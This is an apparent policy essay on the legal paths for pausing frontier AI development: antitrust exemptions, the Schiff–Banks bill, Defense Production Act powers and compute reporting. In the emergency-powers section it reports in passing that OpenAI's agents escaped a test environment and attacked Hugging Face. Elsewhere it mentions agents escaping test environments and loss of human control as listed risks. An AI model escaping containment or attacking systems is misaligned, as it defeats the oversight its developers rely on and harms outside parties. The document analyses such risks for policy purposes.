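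Under European law, an agreement that restricts competition can still be legal if it brings enough progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves some competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. It counted both buyers' savings on electricity and the wider benefit of less pollution.

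AI companies could cite the washing machine decision, but their case would be harder. Buyers of the better washing machines got their money back through lower bills, while AI subscribers would get a service that improved more slowly in exchange for a lower risk of disaster. The commentary published by Wolters Kluwer concludes from the German carmakers' case that companies may cooperate but may not limit the full potential of "any type of technology". Rivals may work together to meet environmental goals when this helps competition, but not as a cover for a cartel, according to the law firm Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel or how legitimate technical cooperation can go*.

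### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

Biologists have twice agreed to pause dangerous research, and both pauses appear to have held. The first concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared this might create bacteria that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. The second came after teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

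| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 1974 | January 2012 |
| Who called for it | 11 scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford | 39 flu researchers |
| What stopped | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Work that could help H5N1 spread between mammals |
| Planned length | Until an international meeting | 60 days |
| Actual length | About seven months | About a year |

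Neither pause had inspectors or fines. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and most of the leading scientists knew one another. The people with the most to lose also signed, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method of gene splicing, and the leaders of both ferret experiments.

Scientists would have gained little by cheating, because they get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach. An AI company can profit from a model without explaining how the model was trained, or use it privately to build a better one.

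The scientists also depended on the same funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the recombinant DNA research and had funded both ferret experiments. The NIH could have cut off funding to any laboratory that ignored the pause. The laboratories had no investors or paying customers to satisfy, and antitrust law was barely relevant because nobody was selling a product. Frontier AI companies raise their money from competing investors, none of whom could stop the whole field by withholding funds.

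Both pauses ended when the researchers had rules to work under, before anyone had proved the experiments safe. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, while still ruling out a few of the most dangerous ones. The NIH turned this approach into conditions for its grants in 1976. The flu researchers declared their pause over in January 2013, but those in the United States or with American funding had to wait for new federal rules, which arrived the following month.

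In October 2014 the government went further as a funder and stopped paying for certain experiments that could make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. It lifted the restriction in December 2017. The pause lasted about three times as long as the flu researchers' own, but it did not bind laboratories that had other sources of money.

The prospect of profit began to strain the recombinant DNA rules soon after Asilomar. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make medicines by gene splicing. The NIH's conditions did not bind private companies, although many said they would follow them. In early 1977 a university team in San Francisco was racing others to copy the insulin gene, which could lead to a valuable drug. The team used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material once they realised their mistake. The public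 did not learn of the breach until that September, even though the team worked in a small field and depended on the NIH for its grants.

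## The request for an antitrust exemption

An antitrust exemption, also called a waiver, would let the AI companies agree to slow down without first defending the agreement in court. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow one that would allow some safety conversations among rivals. Others described a larger request. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he wanted permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about "a broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown.

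An exemption limited to a few catastrophic dangers can still be broad if it lets competitors restrict the thing they compete on most. Customers lose nothing when engineers at two companies compare notes on how an agent escaped from a test environment, but they get worse models for a while if the chief executives agree to train at half speed. A waiver that covers only conversations would therefore not be enough for the limits on progress in Amodei's second step.

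OpenAI held that it needed no exemption, and Altman said the company would not wait for one. That position is reasonable if the companies only want to exchange warnings and agree on tests. It is much harder to defend if they agree to limit the pace of development, given how courts have treated agreements to restrict output. OpenAI had also previously been one of several laboratories that for years suggested antitrust concerns were an obstacle to cooperation on security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

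### Washington's replies

The first public sign of the Trump administration's view came on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors, and that adding an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". Ferguson did not name Anthropic, and Godoy notes that he was giving his personal opinion.

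Ferguson had a point about combining the request for an exemption with the request for regulation. Companies that agree to slow down have the most to fear from a newcomer that doesn't, and costly regulations might keep the newcomer out. But the two requests also overlap, since a law that slowed every frontier developer would make an exemption mostly unnecessary.

Two Republican senators criticised the idea on the same day. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) presents their remarks as a response to exemptions that would "facilitate discussions" about AI, so even this modest version of the request met resistance. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said companies could slow down if they liked, but without legal protection. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Two weeks later, Trump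 and the companies signed an accord that set up regular meetings on safety standards, but because it is voluntary, it cannot shield agreements competitors make at those meetings from antitrust law.

By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging". In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. An online post defending Anthropic's record, preserved by The Code, answers this kind of charge by arguing that the company's preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models, not developers who are catching up.

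That would help with Ferguson's worry about newcomers, but it would also limit how long a slowdown could last. Once the unrestricted developers caught up, either they would have to accept the limit too or they would take the lead. The plan would not help the leading companies' own customers, who are the plaintiffs in *Buist*.

### What the existing routes allow

Companies can already ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division whether it would sue over something they plan to do. The division answers in a business review letter, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions. The companies have to describe their plan in full. A favourable letter means only that the division does not currently intend to sue. It can still decide to sue later, but according to its regulations, it has not brought criminal charges over conduct that a company fully disclosed in its request.

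These letters often take months, which a Just Security article considers too slow when companies discover an urgent danger. Officials can move faster. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, the two agencies promised to answer requests about the emergency within seven days, and the Justice Department soon cleared several medical distributors to work together on supplying protective equipment. But those companies wanted to get more of a product to customers, and a request to hold one back would be much harder to approve, especially for officials who already suspect the applicants of trying to keep out competitors.

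Even a quick and favourable letter would not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit, because such a letter does not bind judges, subscribers, state attorneys general or even the FTC.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, leaving companies less sure what the agencies would tolerate. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others urged them to address cooperation on AI security.

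The old guidelines would not have helped a pause much. They offered some reassurance about joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it, but a pause is meant to include as many of the leading developers as possible. The agencies could issue more permissive guidelines, but they cannot change the Sherman Act or the Supreme Court's reading of it.

Many antitrust specialists still prefer guidelines to an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, and some suggested business review letters. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that weighing safety against competition was arguably contrary to *Professional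 Engineers* and beyond the agencies' expertise.

The second expert's objection points to a weakness in the panel's preferred solution. Guidance can reassure companies about conduct that is probably already legal, such as sharing test results, but it can't legalize an agreement to slow development if the Supreme Court has ruled out safety as a justification for restricting competition.

Two existing statutes offer firmer protection, but for other kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, when American technology companies feared falling behind Japan. It now also covers joint production and some work on standards. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who wins a suit against them can collect only actual losses, instead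 of three times as much. Both protections also apply under state antitrust law.

AI companies could use the act to build a shared laboratory for testing dangerous models, but not to coordinate a slowdown, because its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research or what they sell. The act is also awkward for informal cooperation, since two researchers who want to warn each other quickly about a flaw are unlikely to have a written contract to register.

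The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 works better for warnings. It lets companies exchange information about cyber threats, and help one another deal with them, without violating antitrust law. In 2014 the agencies had said antitrust law was no "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", but companies were still uncertain enough that Congress passed the act 20 months later. A Just Security article presents the act as the model for AI, and notes that the protection probably changed little about what was legal but made companies far more certain of it.

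Sharing a warning about a virus was probably lawful before the 2015 act, but an agreement among rivals to delay their products might well be a crime, so applying the same approach to a slowdown would change the law rather than clarify it. The act is also temporary. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress extended it in February 2026 only until the end of September. Companies planning a two-year pause would want an exemption that lasts at least two years.

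### The Schiff–Banks bill

Congress already had a suitable bill when Amodei made his request. On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay (Congressional Record, July 13). Ten days later they introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would also protect the agreement to delay.

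The announcement by Senator Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. One concern is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. But the text goes well beyond spying. Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI in order to reduce any of six kinds of risk:

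- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
- People lose much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
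- AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.
- An AI system is vulnerable to intruders who could cause one of these outcomes or who work for one of the four countries.

The fourth and fifth risks cover much of what worries Amodei. The list leaves out unemployment, so companies could not use the exemption to give workers time to adjust.

Before slowing down, the companies would have to notify the head of the Antitrust Division in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval. If someone sued, each company would have to show that it had probably acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. The purpose would still count as exclusive if other purposes played no more than an insubstantial part.

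This burden of proof could expose honest companies to lawsuits. Suppose a company delays a training run because it fears losing control of the model, but its finance department also welcomes the savings before a share sale. A plaintiff who obtained the department's emails could argue that money was a substantial part of the reason. The company might eventually win, but judges seldom dismiss a case at the start when the defence depends on the defendant's motives, so the company could still face years of litigation and have to hand over internal documents.

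The Justice Department could also stop a slowdown that companies had undertaken in good faith if it showed a court that the slowdown was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is that China develops threatening AI, so an administration that believed a pause would help China would have an obvious argument. The exemption would therefore be most secure under a government that tolerated the slowdown. It would not protect companies from the European Commission, and it could not protect the *Buist* defendants, who gave no notice before their alleged agreement.

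| Route | Federal suit | Private damages | State attorneys general | Time | Could it cover a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department unlikely to sue, but can change its mind | No protection | No protection | Often months | In theory, but better suited to talk and testing |
| New agency guidelines | Less likely | No protection | No protection | Unknown | Probably only talk and testing |
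| Research and production act | Rule of reason applies | Actual losses only, after notice | Same limits under state law | Notice within 90 days of signing | No, only joint ventures such as shared testing |
| 2015 cybersecurity act | Protected | Protected | Mostly protected | Immediate while the act is in force | No, only cooperation on cyber threats |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Protected if companies prove their purpose, but a court can order a stop | Same defence | Same defence, where state law is consistent with federal law | Immediate after notice, if Congress passes the bill | Yes |

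The bill has support from both parties, and in July the House version had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill at an earlier stage. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

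### Would it protect a pause or a cartel?

A credible pause needs inspections and penalties, but Felstead warns that without an exemption, putting them in writing would create evidence against the companies. With a narrow exemption, companies could write these terms down without that risk and collect the penalties in court.

An exemption that left some legal risk could still lower the companies' expected damages enough to change their decision. In the earlier example, a two-year pause led to $14.4 billion in tripled damages. If the companies thought they had a 50 percent chance of losing in court, their expected cost would be $7.2 billion. If the exemption reduced that chance to 10 percent, the expected cost would fall to $1.44 billion.

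Just Security gives examples of shorter delays that companies might want to coordinate. Suppose several American companies have models with similar hacking abilities, and all but one release them only to trusted partners. Chinese developers can then distil the one on general sale, so the others' restraint achieves little. In another example, companies might be willing to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but only if their rivals did the same.

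Fear of antitrust law seems to be limiting even conversations between AI companies. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He testified that members had been cautious about discussing how to detect distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". His testimony is useful because he is close to the talks, though his members would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article also comes from interested parties, whose institute advised the bill's sponsors.

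The evidence for exempting conversations between companies is much stronger than the evidence for exempting a long slowdown. Meserole's members were worried about conversations, and a law like the 2015 act could solve that problem without allowing anyone to limit research. A statute could protect warnings and tests immediately and require official approval for any agreement to slow down.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts was suspicious because industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The carmakers in Detroit and Germany had also presented their agreements as technical cooperation.

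Several features of the Schiff–Banks bill raise concerns about cartels. The companies' notice to the government would be secret, so subscribers might not know that their provider had agreed to slow down. No official would have to approve the agreement, and it would have no expiry date. The bill excludes price-fixing, market division and boycotts from the protection for sharing information, but does not repeat those exclusions for agreements to delay. It does not specify whose AI the companies may delay, so the leading developers and a chip supplier could conceivably claim protection for an agreement to withhold chips from an outsider they considered reckless.

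The companies would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose, which would be difficult if the company outside the agreement was also taking their customers. An article in Just Security calls abuse "highly unlikely" because of this burden and the Justice Department's power to seek an injunction. That may be too confident, because the department can only challenge abuses it recognises, and most of the evidence about whether a model is dangerous would come from the companies that want to delay it. A public notice, a fixed end date and an independent assessment of the danger would make the exemption harder to misuse. Existing law sometimes requires more supervision than this bill does, for example for voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act and for private conduct that a state authorises and oversees.

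Congress has passed a more limited exemption for self-restraint before. In 1990 it gave the television industry three years to develop voluntary guidelines on violence without breaching antitrust law, but excluded any agreement that led to a boycott. ABC, CBS and NBC published joint standards in 1992. Congress was evidently not satisfied, because in 1996 it required new television sets to include a chip that let parents block violent programmes. The exemption did get competitors to agree on standards, but it could not make them adopt very demanding ones. With cigarettes, Congress had banned broadcast advertising directly instead of granting an exemption.

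Hanley and Rao instead propose structuring the companies' safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Such talks could stay within existing law if the companies discussed only technical dangers, brought antitrust lawyers and each made their own decisions about training and release. Independent experts could also collect reports of accidents and publish warnings, so rivals would not need to discuss their plans with each other. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standard-setting organisation, and another preferred regulation that applied before a model caused harm.

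These alternatives would protect customers better than a secret agreement among the leading companies, but the companies would keep racing until Congress or a regulator acted. A warning might persuade a worried company to stop without persuading a sceptical rival.

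## Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

A president who wanted AI companies to slow down could try to act without waiting for Congress, most likely by using the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could direct private industry for national defence. One part of the Act gives competitors an antitrust defence for agreements that the president initiates. Other parts let the president give companies orders, but Congress wrote them to get more steel and weapons made, so they would be much harder to use to restrict a training run.

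### What the Act contains

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) groups the surviving powers under three titles. Title I lets the government issue priority orders, which suppliers must fill ahead of others, and allocation orders, which control how companies distribute or use materials, services and facilities. Title III covers financial support, such as loans and purchases, to help companies produce more. Title VII covers voluntary agreements among companies. It also covers industrial surveys, in which officials can require a company to report what it makes and what it could make. The Biden administration used the survey power in 2023 to demand reports from AI developers.

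Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times and let it lapse as recently as October and November 2025. It is in force until December 11, 2026, under an extension printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that became law on September 2. The same law extended the 2015 cybersecurity act to that date. As of December 5, Congress does not appear to have extended either act again. If the Defense Production Act lapses again, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

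Section 708, which covers voluntary agreements, does not expire with the rest of the act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains. A president could therefore still broker an agreement if the power to give orders had lapsed.

### Section 708, step by step

The FTC describes these agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems that weaken national defence. Its example is an agreement among shipping companies to make vessels available to the military in an emergency. The process has six steps:

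1. The president formally finds that there may be "a direct threat" to national defence or to the programmes that prepare for it.
2. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated authority, consults the companies. A delegate first needs the Attorney General's approval.
3. The companies work out the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs and that the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The official announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript.
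4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. The government publishes this finding and the text of the agreement.
6. The agreement takes effect for up to five years and can be renewed. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor it throughout.

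A company that follows these steps has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law. The defence also covers meetings to draft the agreement. But the company must prove that it qualifies, and the government must have "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement, in the words of a 1991 amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company's purpose was to violate antitrust law.

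A slowdown might qualify under section 708. The section's title refers to preparedness and the "expansion of production capacity and supply", which suggests that Congress had shortages in mind, but the operative sentence more broadly covers agreements "to help provide for the national defense". The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies could argue that limiting the training of models able to attack power grids fits that definition, and a court would probably hesitate to overrule a president who agreed.

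The Attorney General's finding would be a bigger obstacle. The companies could not proceed without it, and a sceptical official could withhold it by arguing that audits of the kind in the White House accord were a less restrictive way to protect infrastructure. The FTC's chair, who would have to be consulted, has already said he is suspicious of such requests.

The president also has to want the agreement. Companies cannot start the process themselves, although the Schiff–Banks bill would let them. A president may already be able to offer much of the antitrust protection that Amodei asked Congress for. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reports that Trump took the first step for another industry on June 11, 2026, when he made the required finding about shortages in munitions production.

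### The medical supplies agreement of 2020

The government used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals were running out of masks, gowns and ventilators. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored an agreement that let competing manufacturers and distributors coordinate the supply of medical goods.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 27 | President Trump delegates his authority under section 708 to the secretaries of health and homeland security |
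| May 21 | FEMA holds a public meeting to develop the agreement |
| August 17 | FEMA publishes the agreement, which takes effect for five years |
| December | FEMA publishes the first detailed plan, on protective equipment |

After the president's order, FEMA took almost five months to reach an agreement and more than eight to produce the first plan under it. The agreement was only a framework, and companies needed a separate plan of action for each type of product before they could coordinate much. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish doubles every four months, it would quadruple in the time FEMA took to produce that first plan. The law does not require the process to be this slow. The notice periods add up to a few weeks, and AI would involve about five companies instead of a whole supply chain.

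The two-stage design would suit AI quite well. A framework agreement could name the participants, the inspectors and the conditions for a slowdown. A plan of action could then set a compute limit for the next six months, and officials could revise it as models changed.

The pandemic agreement is a poor guide to whether AI companies would comply with a slowdown. Medical suppliers wanted to sell more, and coordination helped them do it. An AI company that left a slowdown could gain customers from those that stayed, and section 708 does not force anyone to join or remain. The companies could put penalties in the contract, since a party that broke a lawful agreement could not use the illegality defense from *Kaiser Steel* to avoid paying. A company that never signed would face no penalty, and its president might be the only person who could reverse that decision.

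### Could an allocation order stop a training run?

A president facing such a company might turn to Title I. Its allocation clause lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he or she considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. A data centre is a facility, and the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. On a literal reading, the president could set the share of a data centre's capacity allocated to frontier training at zero.

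This reading has some support in regulation and precedent. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can direct a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using a facility in a particular way. In October 1950 the government used its new powers to ban the construction of buildings for amusement and recreation. The ban applied to businesses that had no defence contracts.

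The government imposed the ban because the armed forces needed the building materials. During the Korean War it also rationed copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers, so some customers went without goods in order for others to have more of the metal. A pause would instead withhold chips from training because of what the training might produce, whether or not anyone else needed the chips.

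The regulations reflect the older purpose, reserving allocation mainly for cases in which supply falls short of defence needs and priority orders would not work well enough. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs any other way without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips are scarce, but a president who wanted them to stand idle would struggle to justify the order by citing a shortage.

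Courts have had little chance to choose between these readings. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to the former military judge James Baker, whom Rozenshtein cites in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Rozenshtein thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are also wary when officials claim vast powers from unclear wording. An order to halt the development of a leading technology would be a natural case for that doctrine.

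The government might slow training without forbidding it by ordering companies to use some of their chips for other work. For example, it could require a company with 100,000 chips on one training run to reserve 60,000 of them to search critical software for security flaws. If the run slowed in proportion, it would take two and a half times as long. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the government would pay about $86 million a month. Such an order would look much more like a normal use of the Act than a ban would, because the government would be getting something it needed.

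If internal documents showed that officials cared only about slowing the company down, a judge might reject the order as a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The government would have a better case if it really had a backlog of software to check.

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order carries a fine of at most $10,000, which is far too little to affect the two-firm game between companies of this size. It can also carry up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court for an injunction. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can happen within days. Another permanent part of the Act protects people from damages for complying with an order, so a company that obeyed would be fairly safe from claims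 by its customers.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Act to expand, rather than restrict, the use of a frontier developer's model. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept that term.

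Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain if the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Invoking the Act would let them use the software anyway. Rozenshtein notes that these threats fit together badly, since the first treats Claude as essential to national defence and the second treats its maker as a danger to it.

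The legal dispute would have depended on whether Claude without the contractual limits counted as a different product. The government could say that it was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could say that it sold no such product to anyone, and the regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government. He thought an order to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions would be harder to justify and might violate the company's freedom of speech.

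No court settled these questions, because by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat. The legal publication Lawfare reported that Hegseth instead announced the supply-chain designation, with a six-month transition, and that Anthropic promised to challenge it in court.

The episode is fairly good evidence of how presidents are inclined to use the Act. The administration wanted fewer restrictions on a model, and it has otherwise used the Act in 2026 to get more missiles, minerals and fuel. In October it offered up to $150 million to expand refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes about $30.4 billion for the Act. A president could use the same powers to slow AI development, but the officials who run these programmes are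 used to asking companies to produce more.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows how a threat can work without a court victory. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. Baker observes that having a power available is sometimes enough to get a result. A president who had persuaded four companies to slow down could put similar pressure on a fifth, although Anthropic did not give in to such pressure by the deadline.

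### Emergencies with a foreign source

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. President Biden used the act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

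This law fits foreign AI threats better than domestic ones. Chinese spies stealing model weights would plainly be a foreign threat, but the threat came from inside the country when OpenAI's agents broke out of an American test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A president worried about losing control of American models would have to stress how foreign governments or criminals might use them.

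The requirement of a foreign interest in property is just as problematic. A developer training its own model on its own chips in Texas may have no transaction with a foreigner. Government lawyers could point to its foreign shareholders, but on that theory the president could regulate almost any large American company. The statute would work better against the supply of new chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Blocking those imports would slow the growth of compute, but developers could still train on the chips already installed.

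Model releases raise a further problem because the statute exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The ruling left in place the power to prohibit foreign transactions, so it would not directly prevent a ban on chip imports. But it makes basing a domestic pause on a few general words in an emergency law risky.

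### Acting without a statute

If neither law was enough, a president might claim power to act under the Constitution alone. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power.

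Later courts have mostly followed a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

- It is greatest when Congress has authorised the action.
- It is uncertain when Congress has been silent.
- It is weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided.

Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes. At the time, the Defense Production Act allowed presidents to requisition property, but Truman had not used this provision. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who seized a data centre today would therefore have less support from the Act than Truman could have claimed.

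A president who only ordered a company to stop training would not be taking its property, and could argue that Congress has been silent about AI emergencies. The order would then fall, at best, into Justice Jackson's uncertain middle category. It would be even weaker if Congress had recently voted down a bill giving the president power to stop models.

Even an unlawful order can stay in effect for weeks. The government held the steel mills for most of the eight weeks between Truman's order and the Supreme Court's decision, because higher courts suspended an early ruling against him. OpenAI's largest training run was on hold for just over five weeks in the summer. A president could perhaps impose a pause of that length during an acute crisis and lose in court after the danger had passed, but a two-year slowdown would need a valid legal basis.

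### Abuse and duration

The flexibility that might help in a crisis also worries people who fear abuse. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties now use a wartime law as a general-purpose tool to subsidise favoured industries. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most economic intervention, but both parties' records support his point that the law is used broadly. Republicans called Biden's AI reporting rules overreach, and Rozenshtein points out that the Trump administration then threatened something far more coercive.

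The most obvious way for the government to abuse a pause would be to stop some companies and spare others. An allocation order could hold back a developer that had angered the White House while a friendlier rival caught up. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do to make them comply. Section 708 is less open to this abuse because it requires the involvement of several agencies, a published text and the companies' consent.

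Emergency powers also tend to outlast the events that started them. A national emergency under the 1977 law lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can end an emergency by resolution, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. An allocation order must state when it ends, though officials can issue another. None of these laws sets a safety standard for resuming training.

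The DPA Modernization Act, the main proposal in 2026 to change the Defense Production Act, would let a president use the Title I power to give orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The bill would also extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and create a subcommittee to study how emerging technology, including AI, affects national defence. The subcommittee could not stop a model, but other proposals would let the government do so directly.

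The new condition might restrain presidents less than it appears to, since the president declares national emergencies. But the declaration would be public, and a company could use it in court to compare the stated emergency with the order it received.

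## Compute reporting and the checking of a pause

A president who orders companies to stop training has to know which of them are still training, and companies that agree to pause need the same information about one another. Compute is the most practical thing to watch because a frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In 2023 the US government began asking developers to report their largest training runs and clusters of chips.

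### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, relying mainly on the survey power in the Defense Production Act. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023). The reporting thresholds are measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

- Companies that were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to describe the work, their security measures, who held the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests.
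- Anyone who had or acquired a computing cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second had to report its location and total computing power.

For models that learn mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 FLOP. The order also required Commerce to propose rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. These companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models, including those who bought access through a foreign reseller.

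Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed regular reports, under a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that had three steps:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company notifies the department of any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it plans for the next six months.
2. The department sends questions about security, ownership of the weights and safety tests, and the company has 30 days to answer.
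3. The company has 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify a complete one.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Almost no model in use at the time had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, so the reports would mostly have covered the next generation of models. Officials would have learned who was building them, where the largest clusters were and what the companies planned for the next six months. This would have been enough to draw up a list of participants for a pause, but the rule included no routine inspections to verify the reports.

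### Whether a report arrives in time

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, has a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP per second, which is the order's threshold for clusters. If training uses 40 percent of that, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster ten times as large needs about three days.

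Suppose a company files its April 15 report with no such run in its plans, changes its mind a week later and trains from May 1 to May 30. Its next report is due on July 15, 46 days after the run ends. If the department sends its questions that day, the answers may not arrive until August 14. But if the company had planned the run by April 15, officials would have heard about it two weeks before it began. The rule would therefore have given useful warning of long-term plans, but not of sudden decisions or runs that a company concealed.

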